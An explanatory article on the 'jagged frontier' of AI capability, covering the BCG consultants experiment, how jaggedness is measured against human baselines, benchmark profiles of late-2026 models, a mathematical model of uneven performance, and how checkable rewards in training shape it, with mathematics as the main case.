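# The jagged frontier of AI ability, and how it looks inside mathematics

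## What it means to call AI ability jagged

The ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is called jagged when it does much better on some tasks than on others, relative to how hard people find them. Some writers call this spikiness or unevenness. Most of the discussion concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, in the summer of 2025 AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. A few months later, as Metz reports in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), a software engineer told several chatbots that a car had to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They recommended walking, which would have left the car behind.

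A system's capability frontier is the boundary between the tasks it can do to a given standard and the tasks it cannot. The boundary depends on the standard, since a model may draft a press release well enough for a first version but not well enough to send out. To call the boundary smooth or jagged, we first have to order the tasks, usually by how hard people find them. Let h(t) be the human difficulty of a task t, and let p(t) be the chance that the system gets it right. The frontier is smooth if p falls steadily as h rises, so that the system mostly succeeds below some level of difficulty and mostly fails above it. The frontier is jagged if two tasks have about the same h but very different p, or if the system does far better on the task that people find harder.

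Whether a system looks jagged depends on how the tasks are ordered. Ranking them by the system's own success rate trivially gives every system a smooth frontier. Ranking them by how much computation they take a machine makes people look jagged, since people recognise a friend's face at a glance but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, therefore calls the concept "inherently anthropocentric". It adds that, because people are uneven too, a model with the same peaks and valleys as the human population would count as smooth, as would one that fell short of people by an equal margin at everything.

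### The experiment that gave the idea its name

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026), a study of management consultants. The researchers ran the experiment in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level, and first released the results as a working paper that September. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable model available but long since overtaken.

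Every consultant first did a task without AI, to give a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write good prompts. About half of the consultants (385) did 18 tasks that the team expected to lie inside the frontier. Working for an imaginary shoe company, they proposed new products, divided the market into segments, drafted a press release and wrote a rousing memo to staff. The other 373 had to solve a business problem that BCG had designed to lie outside the frontier, using figures and interviews, and argue for their answer.

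| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: average quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Inside: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Outside: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Outside: average score for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe-company tasks, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster, and graders preferred their results. On the outside problem, about 65% of the consultants in the two AI groups answered correctly, compared with 84% of those without AI. That is a drop of 19 percentage points, or more than a fifth in relative terms. (The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but its own figures and MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* show that it means percentage points.) The consultants with the overview did worst, 11 points below the other AI group, but with about 120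 people in each group, that gap is only suggestive.

In the bottom row of the table, consultants with AI wrote more coherent answers but got more of them wrong, so a reader who judged by the prose would have trusted the less accurate group.

The experiment is limited evidence about AI. It measured people using a model, and part of the drop comes from consultants who stopped checking its answers. It also included only one problem outside the frontier, which BCG chose because GPT-4 would answer it wrongly but convincingly. Mollick wrote at the time, in the newsletter One Useful Thing, that such a problem was hard to find. The experiment shows that a task can be outside the frontier without experts in the work noticing, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many such tasks there are.

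### How the words spread

Mollick's newsletter post pictured the frontier as an invisible fortress wall, with towers jutting out in some places and stretches folding back in others. Most later writers borrowed this image. Distance from the centre stands for difficulty, and two tasks that seem equally hard can lie on opposite sides of the wall, so that AI can do one but not the other. In Mollick's example, GPT-4 wrote good sonnets but kept missing the word count when asked for a poem of exactly 50 words. Mollick attributed this to the model's handling text in tokens (chunks that need not be whole words).

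The phrase "jagged intelligence" came later. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a social media post of 25 July 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. Karpathy used it to describe how the best LLMs could solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with ones he called very dumb. One of them had just given the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Three minutes after the post, Mollick replied with a link to the consultants paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have seen it before. Newspapers often credit Karpathy with the coinage, and he did coin the phrase, but the idea is older.

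People also came to describe jaggedness in terms of spikes. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, imagined the spikes "getting more spiky". Morris and colleagues write of spikes and valleys. All these words describe the same thing, but the experiment and the later measurements use different quantities for h. Dell'Acqua and colleagues meant how difficult a task appears to the people doing it, while Morris and colleagues mean how well people actually score on it. Apparent difficulty matters more to somebody deciding whether to hand a task to an AI, but scores are easier to measure.

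### Neighbouring ideas

Jaggedness is closely related to Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning took machines relatively little computation, while low-level perception took a great deal. Toner gives the example that the leading models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. The paradox is that what comes effortlessly to people is hard for machines. Jaggedness is the broader claim that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, so one can't predict the frontier simply by reversing human intuition. Moravec's paradox doesn't explain the sonnet and the 50-word poem, for example, because neither task involves perception or comes effortlessly to people.

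Jaggedness is different from random inconsistency. An LLM usually picks its words partly by chance, so it may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. A system that is right 70% of the time on every task is unreliable but not jagged, because its success rate is the same across tasks. One that always succeeds at sonnets and always fails at 50-word poems is very jagged, even though its results are consistent. The two systems differ in local reliability, which is how likely a system is to be right on one particular task, as opposed to on average. Jaggedness and inconsistency are easy to confuse in practice, because a tester who tries each task only once cannot tell a weak spot from bad luck.

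People's abilities are uneven too, because people specialise. A good surgeon may be a hopeless electrician, but this isn't usually called jaggedness. In people, one skill often predicts ability at similar skills, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review. Somebody who can multiply fractions, for example, can nearly always add whole numbers. Karpathy, quoted by Metz, makes the stronger claim that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood, but this is too neat for adults, who do specialise. We can also often predict what people can't do from how they have spent their time, so a surgeon's ignorance of wiring is no surprise. Both kinds of inference are shaky with an LLM, so a user who has watched it succeed at one task has learned less than usual about how it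 will do on similar tasks.

### Three scales

Unevenness is easiest to see between whole domains. ScienceBlog's *AI Can Win a Gold Medal in Mathematics* (2026) contrasts an olympiad gold medal with reading photographs of analog clocks, which the same class of systems does correctly about half the time. That is far better than chance, since a clock face shows 720 different times to the minute, though the article compares it to flipping a coin. Such examples become outdated quickly. Metz notes that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had disappeared by April 2026.

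Within a single domain, a system can be strong in one field or at one kind of task and weak in another. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that this olympiad-level model of 2025 had become better at using background knowledge and at precise computation, but showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations. Mathematicians use all of these skills in their work, and an average across them would describe none of them well. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed jaggedness within mathematics as a subject of its own on an Epoch AI podcast.

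At the finest scale, AI ability can differ between two tasks that look alike. The Yale Review essay gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added an irrelevant detail to word problems from a school-level benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". A careful reader would see that the total is 190 with or without the detail about size. Several models did far worse with the extra words than without them.

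Evidence about jaggedness at one scale is a poor guide to jaggedness at the others. A model can become as good at reading clocks as it is at mathematics while its ability within mathematics stays as uneven as before, and it can score well across a whole field but still fail oddly on particular questions. People who say AI is becoming "less jagged" often don't specify which of these gaps has narrowed.

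### Why look inside mathematics

Mathematics is a good subject for studying jaggedness because its questions are clear and judging an answer seldom depends on taste. In the consultants' experiment, by contrast, graders had to judge whether one press release was better than another. A mathematical claim needs a proof, which is a series of statements ending in the claim, where each statement follows logically from the starting assumptions or earlier statements. Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and symbols and skip steps that a colleague could fill in, so checking a long proof can take experts months, and they sometimes miss a mistake.

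Lean removes most of that burden. It consists of a formal language, in which a human or machine writes the proof, and a program that checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches what they meant to ask. Once they have, nobody needs to trust the author, which is especially important when the author is an LLM that writes wrong arguments as fluently as right ones.

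Mathematicians can give an AI system benchmark problems or open problems. A benchmark problem has an answer that its makers already know. FrontierMath, which Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) tracks, has 300 such problems in its main set, which can take expert mathematicians hours or days. (OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it.) An open problem is one that nobody has yet answered in print. Epoch AI has collected open problems that had resisted serious attempts by professionals. A system cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem from its training text, though it may have read most of the ideas that the answer needs.

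Mathematics also shows how fast the frontier moves. In 2023 Mollick listed basic mathematics among the tasks that were surprisingly hard for LLMs. In December 2025, One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* gave very hard mathematics as an example of what they do well. Part of the reason is that developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, which gives mathematics an advantage over many other domains. The economist Joshua Gans warns in Metz's article that coding is not representative of everything AI does, for much the same reason. His warning also applies to mathematics, where any unevenness persists despite unusually good conditions for training.

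Within mathematics, though, comparisons are fairer than almost anywhere else. Proofs in number theory, geometry and combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging finite collections) must all meet the same standard, so a system's better record in one of them is not due to more lenient grading. There are also records of human difficulty, h, which most other kinds of work lack. Contest results show how many strong students solved each problem, and for a famous open problem we know when it was posed and who has tried to solve it.

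## How unevenness across domains is measured

Different domains share no standard like mathematical proof, so measuring how jagged a system is first requires a way to compare tasks as different as reading a clock and fixing a program. Most attempts begin with an ability profile, which lists a score for each ability instead of averaging them. These scores alone don't show jaggedness because they don't account for how hard people find each test.

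### Measuring the distance from people

Morris and colleagues deal with this by measuring each score against human scores on the same task. They take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the human scores (roughly, how far people typically fall from their own average):

z = (x − μ) / σ

A model with a z of 0 matches the average person. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model with a z of 2 beats about 98% of people. A very high z on one task could outweigh the z values on all the others, so z is clipped to the range from −C to C. With C set to 3, the upper limit is at about the 99.9th percentile of people.

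Their jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across the N tasks in the profile, where z̄ is the average of those scores:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

J is 0 when all the z-scores are equal, and it can't exceed C. The change in jaggedness from one model generation to the next is the later J minus the earlier J.

To illustrate the method, the paper compares two Google models on the AIME, a 15-question American school mathematics contest, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

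| | Human average (and standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8%) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between their z-scores. J fell because the newer model improved more on the puzzles, where the older one was weak, than on the contest.

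The example also shows how much J depends on which people are used as the baseline. Students sit the AIME only after doing well in an earlier contest, so the human average in the first row comes from strong young mathematicians, while the average in the second row comes from a general sample. Typical adults would score close to zero on the AIME. If they were the baseline, both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. With the same answers, both would then look at least a third more jagged, with a J of about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

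J also has a problem at the top of the scale. A model with full marks on both tests would have a z of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, because the average person is closer to full marks on the puzzles. Its J would be 0.47, so even a perfect scorer would count as somewhat jagged. As any model nears full marks on both tests, its J will approach 0.47, whatever the model can or can't do outside them. A falling J may therefore mean that the tests have become too easy to show the remaining gaps.

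### Choosing what goes into the profile

J also depends on which tasks the tester includes. A model with a z of 2 on every mathematics test and −1 on every vision test has a J of 1.5 if there is one test of each kind. With six mathematics tests and one vision test, J drops to about 1.05, because most of the z-scores are now the same. A developer could make a model look more even just by adding more tests of what it already does well.

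Morris and colleagues suggest three ways to choose what to test. The first is to use the ten to twenty broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as memory and reasoning. This gives a profile short enough to read, but it leaves out any skills that people lack, and a user may learn little about real work from a weakness in "memory". The second is to test practical skills, which are easier to interpret, but there are far too many of them. One American government list has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The third is to weight tasks by how people use AI, which suits policymakers, but the weights change as that use changes.

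In practice, most profiles consist of whatever benchmarks exist, and researchers have studied some abilities much more than others. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted 15,934 conference papers about LLMs by which of 14 abilities they studied. They found that 22.3% of the papers directly studied understanding the meaning of language and 21.3% directly studied reasoning, while six of the abilities each appeared in fewer than 2%. A count of papers is not a count of good tests, but a profile built from this literature will have a lot of detail about reasoning and large gaps elsewhere, where a model could have either serious weaknesses or strengths.

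### Measuring generality

Other measures start from breadth. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should ask how general a model is instead of how intelligent it is. It defines generality as the model's expected performance, E[f(t)], over tasks drawn from a distribution Q, where f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives how often each task comes up.

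This is an average, so it conceals unevenness. One model might fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest ones, and the two could have the same expected performance. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a second quantity. They group tasks by difficulty h and plot ψ(h), the model's average success at each level of difficulty. For a system with a smooth frontier, the curve stays high and then drops. They measure the spread S of the model's successes along the difficulty axis, and take generality to be its reciprocal:

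S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and generality = 1/S

Here h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by ψ. A small S means the successes cluster on the easier tasks, and a large S is supposed to mean they are scattered.

As written, though, the formula depends on a model's strength as well as its scatter. If a model solves every task up to difficulty H and none beyond it, its frontier is perfectly clean, yet its S² is H³/12. A stronger model with an equally clean cut-off at twice the difficulty has an S about 2.8 times as large, so it counts as much less general. A more sensible measure would be the width of the band in which the curve falls from near 1 to near 0.

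Even a repaired version would miss much of what people mean by jaggedness, because ψ averages over all tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose sonnets and 50-word poems are equally hard for people. A model that always succeeds at sonnets and never at 50-word poems has the same ψ as one that succeeds at each half the time. J treats each task separately, so it can distinguish these two models, but it requires human scores for every task.

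### One number predicts most benchmark scores

Although AI ability is uneven, models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

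In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, explains this. Researchers usually look for such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test takers. In people, that sum typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). In LLMs the share is often higher. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found 66% for 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

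Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the idea to work. They gave each model a single capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. The researchers then fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fitted formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. C also predicted how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model starts to fail at it, even though task length was not used in the fit. Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled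 version of C as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The common factor is real, but several things make it look stronger than it is. One, as Epoch AI points out, is that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In a sample of models from 2019 to 2025, a model's score on almost any task therefore predicts its score on almost any other, just as shoe size predicts vocabulary among children aged 3 to 12. Krakauer tried to avoid this by splitting the models by release period. On four benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that, when models trained to reason at length had arrived. The drop would fit growing specialisation. But with only four models, the main factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks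 have nothing in common, and Krakauer treats the drop as provisional.

Other analyses separate ability into several factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, which found factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). But these factors were far from independent. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so bigger models tended to be better at several things at once.

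Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the variation left after removing the main factor. In its data, which excluded benchmarks from before 2023, the main factor accounted for only about half of the variation. Models that scored high on a weaker second factor, barely distinguishable from noise, tended to be good at long computer tasks and bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this factor were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their own formula. Claude models scored higher than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and several scored lower than it predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

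Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

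### Why both findings can be true

A strong common factor is compatible with a jagged frontier, because factor analysis compares models with each other, while jaggedness describes how a model compares with people.

Suppose three models score 10%, 30% and 50% on reading clocks and 50%, 70% and 90% on a mathematics test. Either of a model's scores predicts the other exactly, so a single factor accounts for all of the variation. Suppose also that people score 90% on the clocks and 20% on the mathematics. The weakest model is then 80 points behind people on clocks and 30 ahead in mathematics, while the strongest is 40 behind and 70 ahead. The difference between the two gaps is 110 points for all three models, so the stronger models are just as jagged as the weakest, despite scoring higher on both tests.

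The formula from Ho and colleagues shows why this happens in general. It is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, because in their formula the log-odds of a score is simply α(C − D). Set α to 1, and suppose that people's scores follow the same rule, but with an ability C* and difficulties D* of their own. A model's lead over people on a benchmark is then

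(C − C*) − (D − D*)

The first bracket is the same on every benchmark and rises as models improve. The second measures how much harder a benchmark is for machines than for people. It is the same for every model but varies across benchmarks, and that variation is the jaggedness. The usual factor analysis first subtracts each benchmark's average score, which removes the second bracket. Such a study could therefore find a perfect common factor however jagged AI was.

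Users can sometimes avoid a model's weak spot by switching to another model of similar overall strength, because the common factor doesn't account for everything. If it did, all models would have the same strengths and weaknesses. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Astra's score on mathematics benchmarks alone is 170, a record. These figures compare Astra only with other models, so they don't show whether it is closer to good mathematicians than to good programmers.

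We need to compare models with a human standard as well as with each other, because even the best model may not meet it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

### How the ranking can flip

Comparing a model with people still leaves the choice of which people, and of what units to measure the gap in. Either choice can change which of two models is more jagged. Suppose two models and two groups of people take the same four tests, with these invented scores:

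| | Reading charts | Mathematics | Coding | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 80% | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Experts | 90% | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| Model A | 60% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 30% | 99% |

For each test, subtract the human score from the model's. As a simple measure of jaggedness, take the distance between the model's best gap and its worst. (The standard deviation of the four gaps, which is closer to J, puts the models in the same order in every row below.)

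| Baseline and units | Model A | Model B | More jagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adults, percentage points | 60 | 30 | A |
| Experts, percentage points | 21 | 40 | B |
| Typical adults, log-odds | 2.8 | 3.4 | B |
| Typical adults, task length in minutes | 216 | 318 | B |

Model A looks uneven compared with typical adults, because it scores 40 points higher than they do in mathematics and 20 points lower on charts. It looks fairly even compared with experts, whom it trails by 9 to 30 points in every domain. Model B matches the experts at proofreading but trails them by 40 points in mathematics.

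Log-odds can reverse which of two leads is larger, because they stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Model B leads typical adults by only nine points in proofreading, but it makes one mistake for every 99 successes, while typical adults make one for every nine. That is an elevenfold improvement in the odds, compared with a sixfold improvement for Model A's 40-point lead in mathematics.

The last row assumes that each test contains tasks of many lengths, and that each extra ten percentage points means a model can handle tasks that take a person twice as long. A score of 10% then corresponds to one-minute tasks, 50% to 16 minutes and 90% to a little over four hours. Converting scores to minutes stretches only the top of the scale, where model B's proofreading score lies, so model B becomes the more jagged one. Counting doublings instead of minutes gives the same spacing as percentage points,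 which makes model A the more jagged one again.

Which of these units is best depends on the purpose. Someone who has to correct every mistake by hand may care most about the error rate, and so about something like log-odds, while an employer who wants to save working hours has reason to prefer minutes. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the choice of units is a problem for every measure of AI progress. We can often tell that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the scale we choose. If task length were a true scale of ability, for example, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that came before Opus 4.5. Claims that AI has become more or less jagged are open to the same doubt unless they also hold in other units.

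### The profile in late 2026

Subject to those warnings, the scores below show roughly how the leading systems stood. The first three are for Claude Fable 5.2 and come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). The last is from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, published in April.

| Test | A single task | Score | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
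| Humanity's Last Exam | An expert-level question from one of many academic subjects | 74.2%, with tools | Specialists, each in their own subject |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A change to a software project | 49.1% | What the project's maintainer would accept |
| Remote Labor Index | A paid freelance project | 41.3% | The work of a professional freelancer |
| Analog clocks | Reading the time from a picture | About 50% | About 90% for people |

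The clock result is older than the others, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is better at vision than its predecessors, so the gap may have narrowed.

The percentages in the column of scores are shares of different things, so comparing them doesn't show that AI is much better at academic questions than at freelance work, or about as good at clocks as at code. Humanity's Last Exam requires a model to answer questions correctly, while the Remote Labor Index requires it to deliver whole projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the index consists of 240 real commissions in 23 fields, from architecture to audio production, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. A project with one serious flaw may earn nothing, even if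 the AI did most of the work well.

The human standards differ just as much. Professionals define success on the Remote Labor Index, so a competent freelancer would score close to 100% almost by definition, far above 41.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, hardly any individual could approach 74.2%, because nobody is an expert in so many subjects. Compared with a single person, AI is probably at a peak on the exam and clearly in a valley on clock reading, although 74.2% and 50% don't look so far apart. To calculate J, we would need the average and spread of scores for the same group of people on all four tests.

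Scores also depend on which benchmarks are used and how the models are tested. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention. If so, a collection of well-known benchmarks will make AI look worse at many things than a random sample of tasks would. A score also reflects the whole set-up, not just the model. The earlier Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, up from a best score of 2.5% at the index's launch in October 2025. In the Fable 5 test, a second AI agent checked the model's work and sent it back for corrections. According to 新智元, Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while its competitors had $50.

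Percentage scores may not capture some of the remaining unevenness. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the new model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with important gaps. Mollick writes that these gaps are no longer about simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

Such tests would be easier to compare if they shared a unit of difficulty. The time a task takes people is an obvious candidate, since every kind of work takes time. It works fairly well within programming, where models are more likely to fail at tasks that take people longer. 新智元 reports that this relationship does not hold across the varied projects of the Remote Labor Index.

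## Why strong and weak tasks lie side by side

Measures of unevenness show that a system does well at one task and badly at a similar one, but not why. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents a small mathematical model in which performance is uneven in this way even though the system makes the best possible use of everything it knows. The model leaves out how LLMs work inside because Gans, an economist, wanted to study when people should rely on a tool whose weak spots they can't see.

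### Known points and the gaps between them

In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task x is a number, Y(x), which drifts up and down at random along the line as a Brownian motion. The difference between the answers to two tasks follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance (the average squared difference) equal to the distance between the tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but the path is so rough that even a small step can change the answer noticeably.

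The system has the exact answer at certain known points, which lie scattered at random with an average of λ points per unit of length. For any other task, it takes the nearest known point on each side, joins their answers with a straight line and reads off a guess. If the gap between those points has length X, and the task is a distance d from the left end, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = d(X − d) / X

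This local error is zero at the known points, rises to X/4 in the middle of the gap, and averages X/6 over the gap.

The average error over all tasks depends on how long a gap the typical task falls in. Gaps have an average length of 1/λ, but a random task is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps cover more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Gaps of length X occur with density λe^(−λX), so the chance of landing in one is proportional to X times that. The gap around a random task then has an average length of 2/λ, twice the plain average, which gives

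average error = (1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ)

Gans illustrates the paradox with a bridge whose pillars stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but the long gaps make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the gap beneath someone crossing it averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the pillars stand for known points, the average error is 6.8/6, or about 1.13. The table applies the same formulas to bridges with extra pillars.

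| Known points | Gaps in every 10 metres | Average error | Middle of a shortest gap | Middle of a longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bridge | 2, 8 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Twice as many points | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| One extra point, in the short gap | 1, 1, 8 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| One extra point, in the long gap | 2, 4, 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Doubling the number of points halves the average error, but the error at the worst spot is still four times the error in the middle of a short gap. Gans proves the equivalent for randomly scattered points, showing that the standard deviation of the gap lengths equals their average however dense the points are. Gans concludes that making a system bigger makes it more reliable without changing the pattern of unevenness.

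That conclusion holds for ratios but not for differences or for a fixed standard. In the second row, the difference between the two midpoints falls from 1.5 to 0.75. If a user can accept an error of up to 1, 57% of tasks exceed that limit on the original bridge, and none do after the doubling. With randomly scattered points, a few long gaps always remain, but the share of tasks over any fixed limit shrinks towards zero as λ grows.

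Where the new points go matters about as much as how many there are. One point in the middle of the long gap improves the average almost as much as two points spread evenly, while one in the short gap does almost nothing. On a benchmark with one question per gap, the average error would fall from 0.83 to 0.56 whether the new point went in the long gap or the short one, so a developer who trained for the benchmark would have no reason to choose the long gap.

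The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Its tasks lie on a line, while real tasks differ in many ways at once, though Gans shows that random tasks still fall disproportionately into large gaps in higher dimensions. Its answers are numbers that can be slightly wrong, whereas a proof is usually either valid or not. Its known points are equally dense everywhere, and Gans notes that sparser regions would stay hard even for a large system.

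The model's most important omission is h, the difficulty of a task for people. If people had the same known points as the system, they would struggle with the same tasks and the system's frontier would look smooth. To explain jaggedness, we also need to explain why the system's gaps are in different places from ours.

### Rewards that a computer can check

The most popular explanation is how developers train LLMs after the models have learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when the model can start the problem again thousands of times, each attempt takes little compute, and scoring is automatic. *The State Of LLMs 2025* gives mathematics and code as the typical cases. A program can compare a final number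 with the known answer, or run a piece of code to see if it works. Lean can check whole proofs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-Prover used the results of Lean's checks in this way to train a model to write proofs.

No comparable program can score a rousing memo to staff. Karpathy wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, a December 2025 post, that LLMs "spike" in ability near the domains where such checking is possible. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a commentator's summary of a later talk, adds that these domains also get more of the environments in which models practise. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, from April 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had similarly observed that models trained to reason were good where there was a clear correct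 answer but not elsewhere, and that this seemed to be making AI more jagged.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far checkable rewards explain this. They trained copies of one small model (four billion parameters) on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward separately. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences that scores the whole response without access to the correct answer.

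| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (contest problems) | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

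The first three score columns show the percentage of correct answers. The last shows how often a judging model preferred the response over a reference model's, adjusted for length.

Training on checked mathematics did create an uneven profile, but the unevenness unexpectedly came from conversation, where the model fell far behind one trained on chat. A checker that scores only the final answer doesn't reward anything else that makes a response good. In mathematics and code, the chat-trained model improved almost as much as the checked one, so the checker gave mathematics little that other training didn't.

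This evidence comes from briefly training a small model. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain in mathematics came within the first 1,000 prompts, which suggests that brief training mainly brings out what the model has already learned from text. Leading developers train much longer on much harder problems. The checker's advantage in mathematics was also largest on the AIME, the hardest contest in the table (14.3% against 11.7% for chat). If that advantage grows with difficulty, checkable rewards could matter far more for research problems than this experiment shows.

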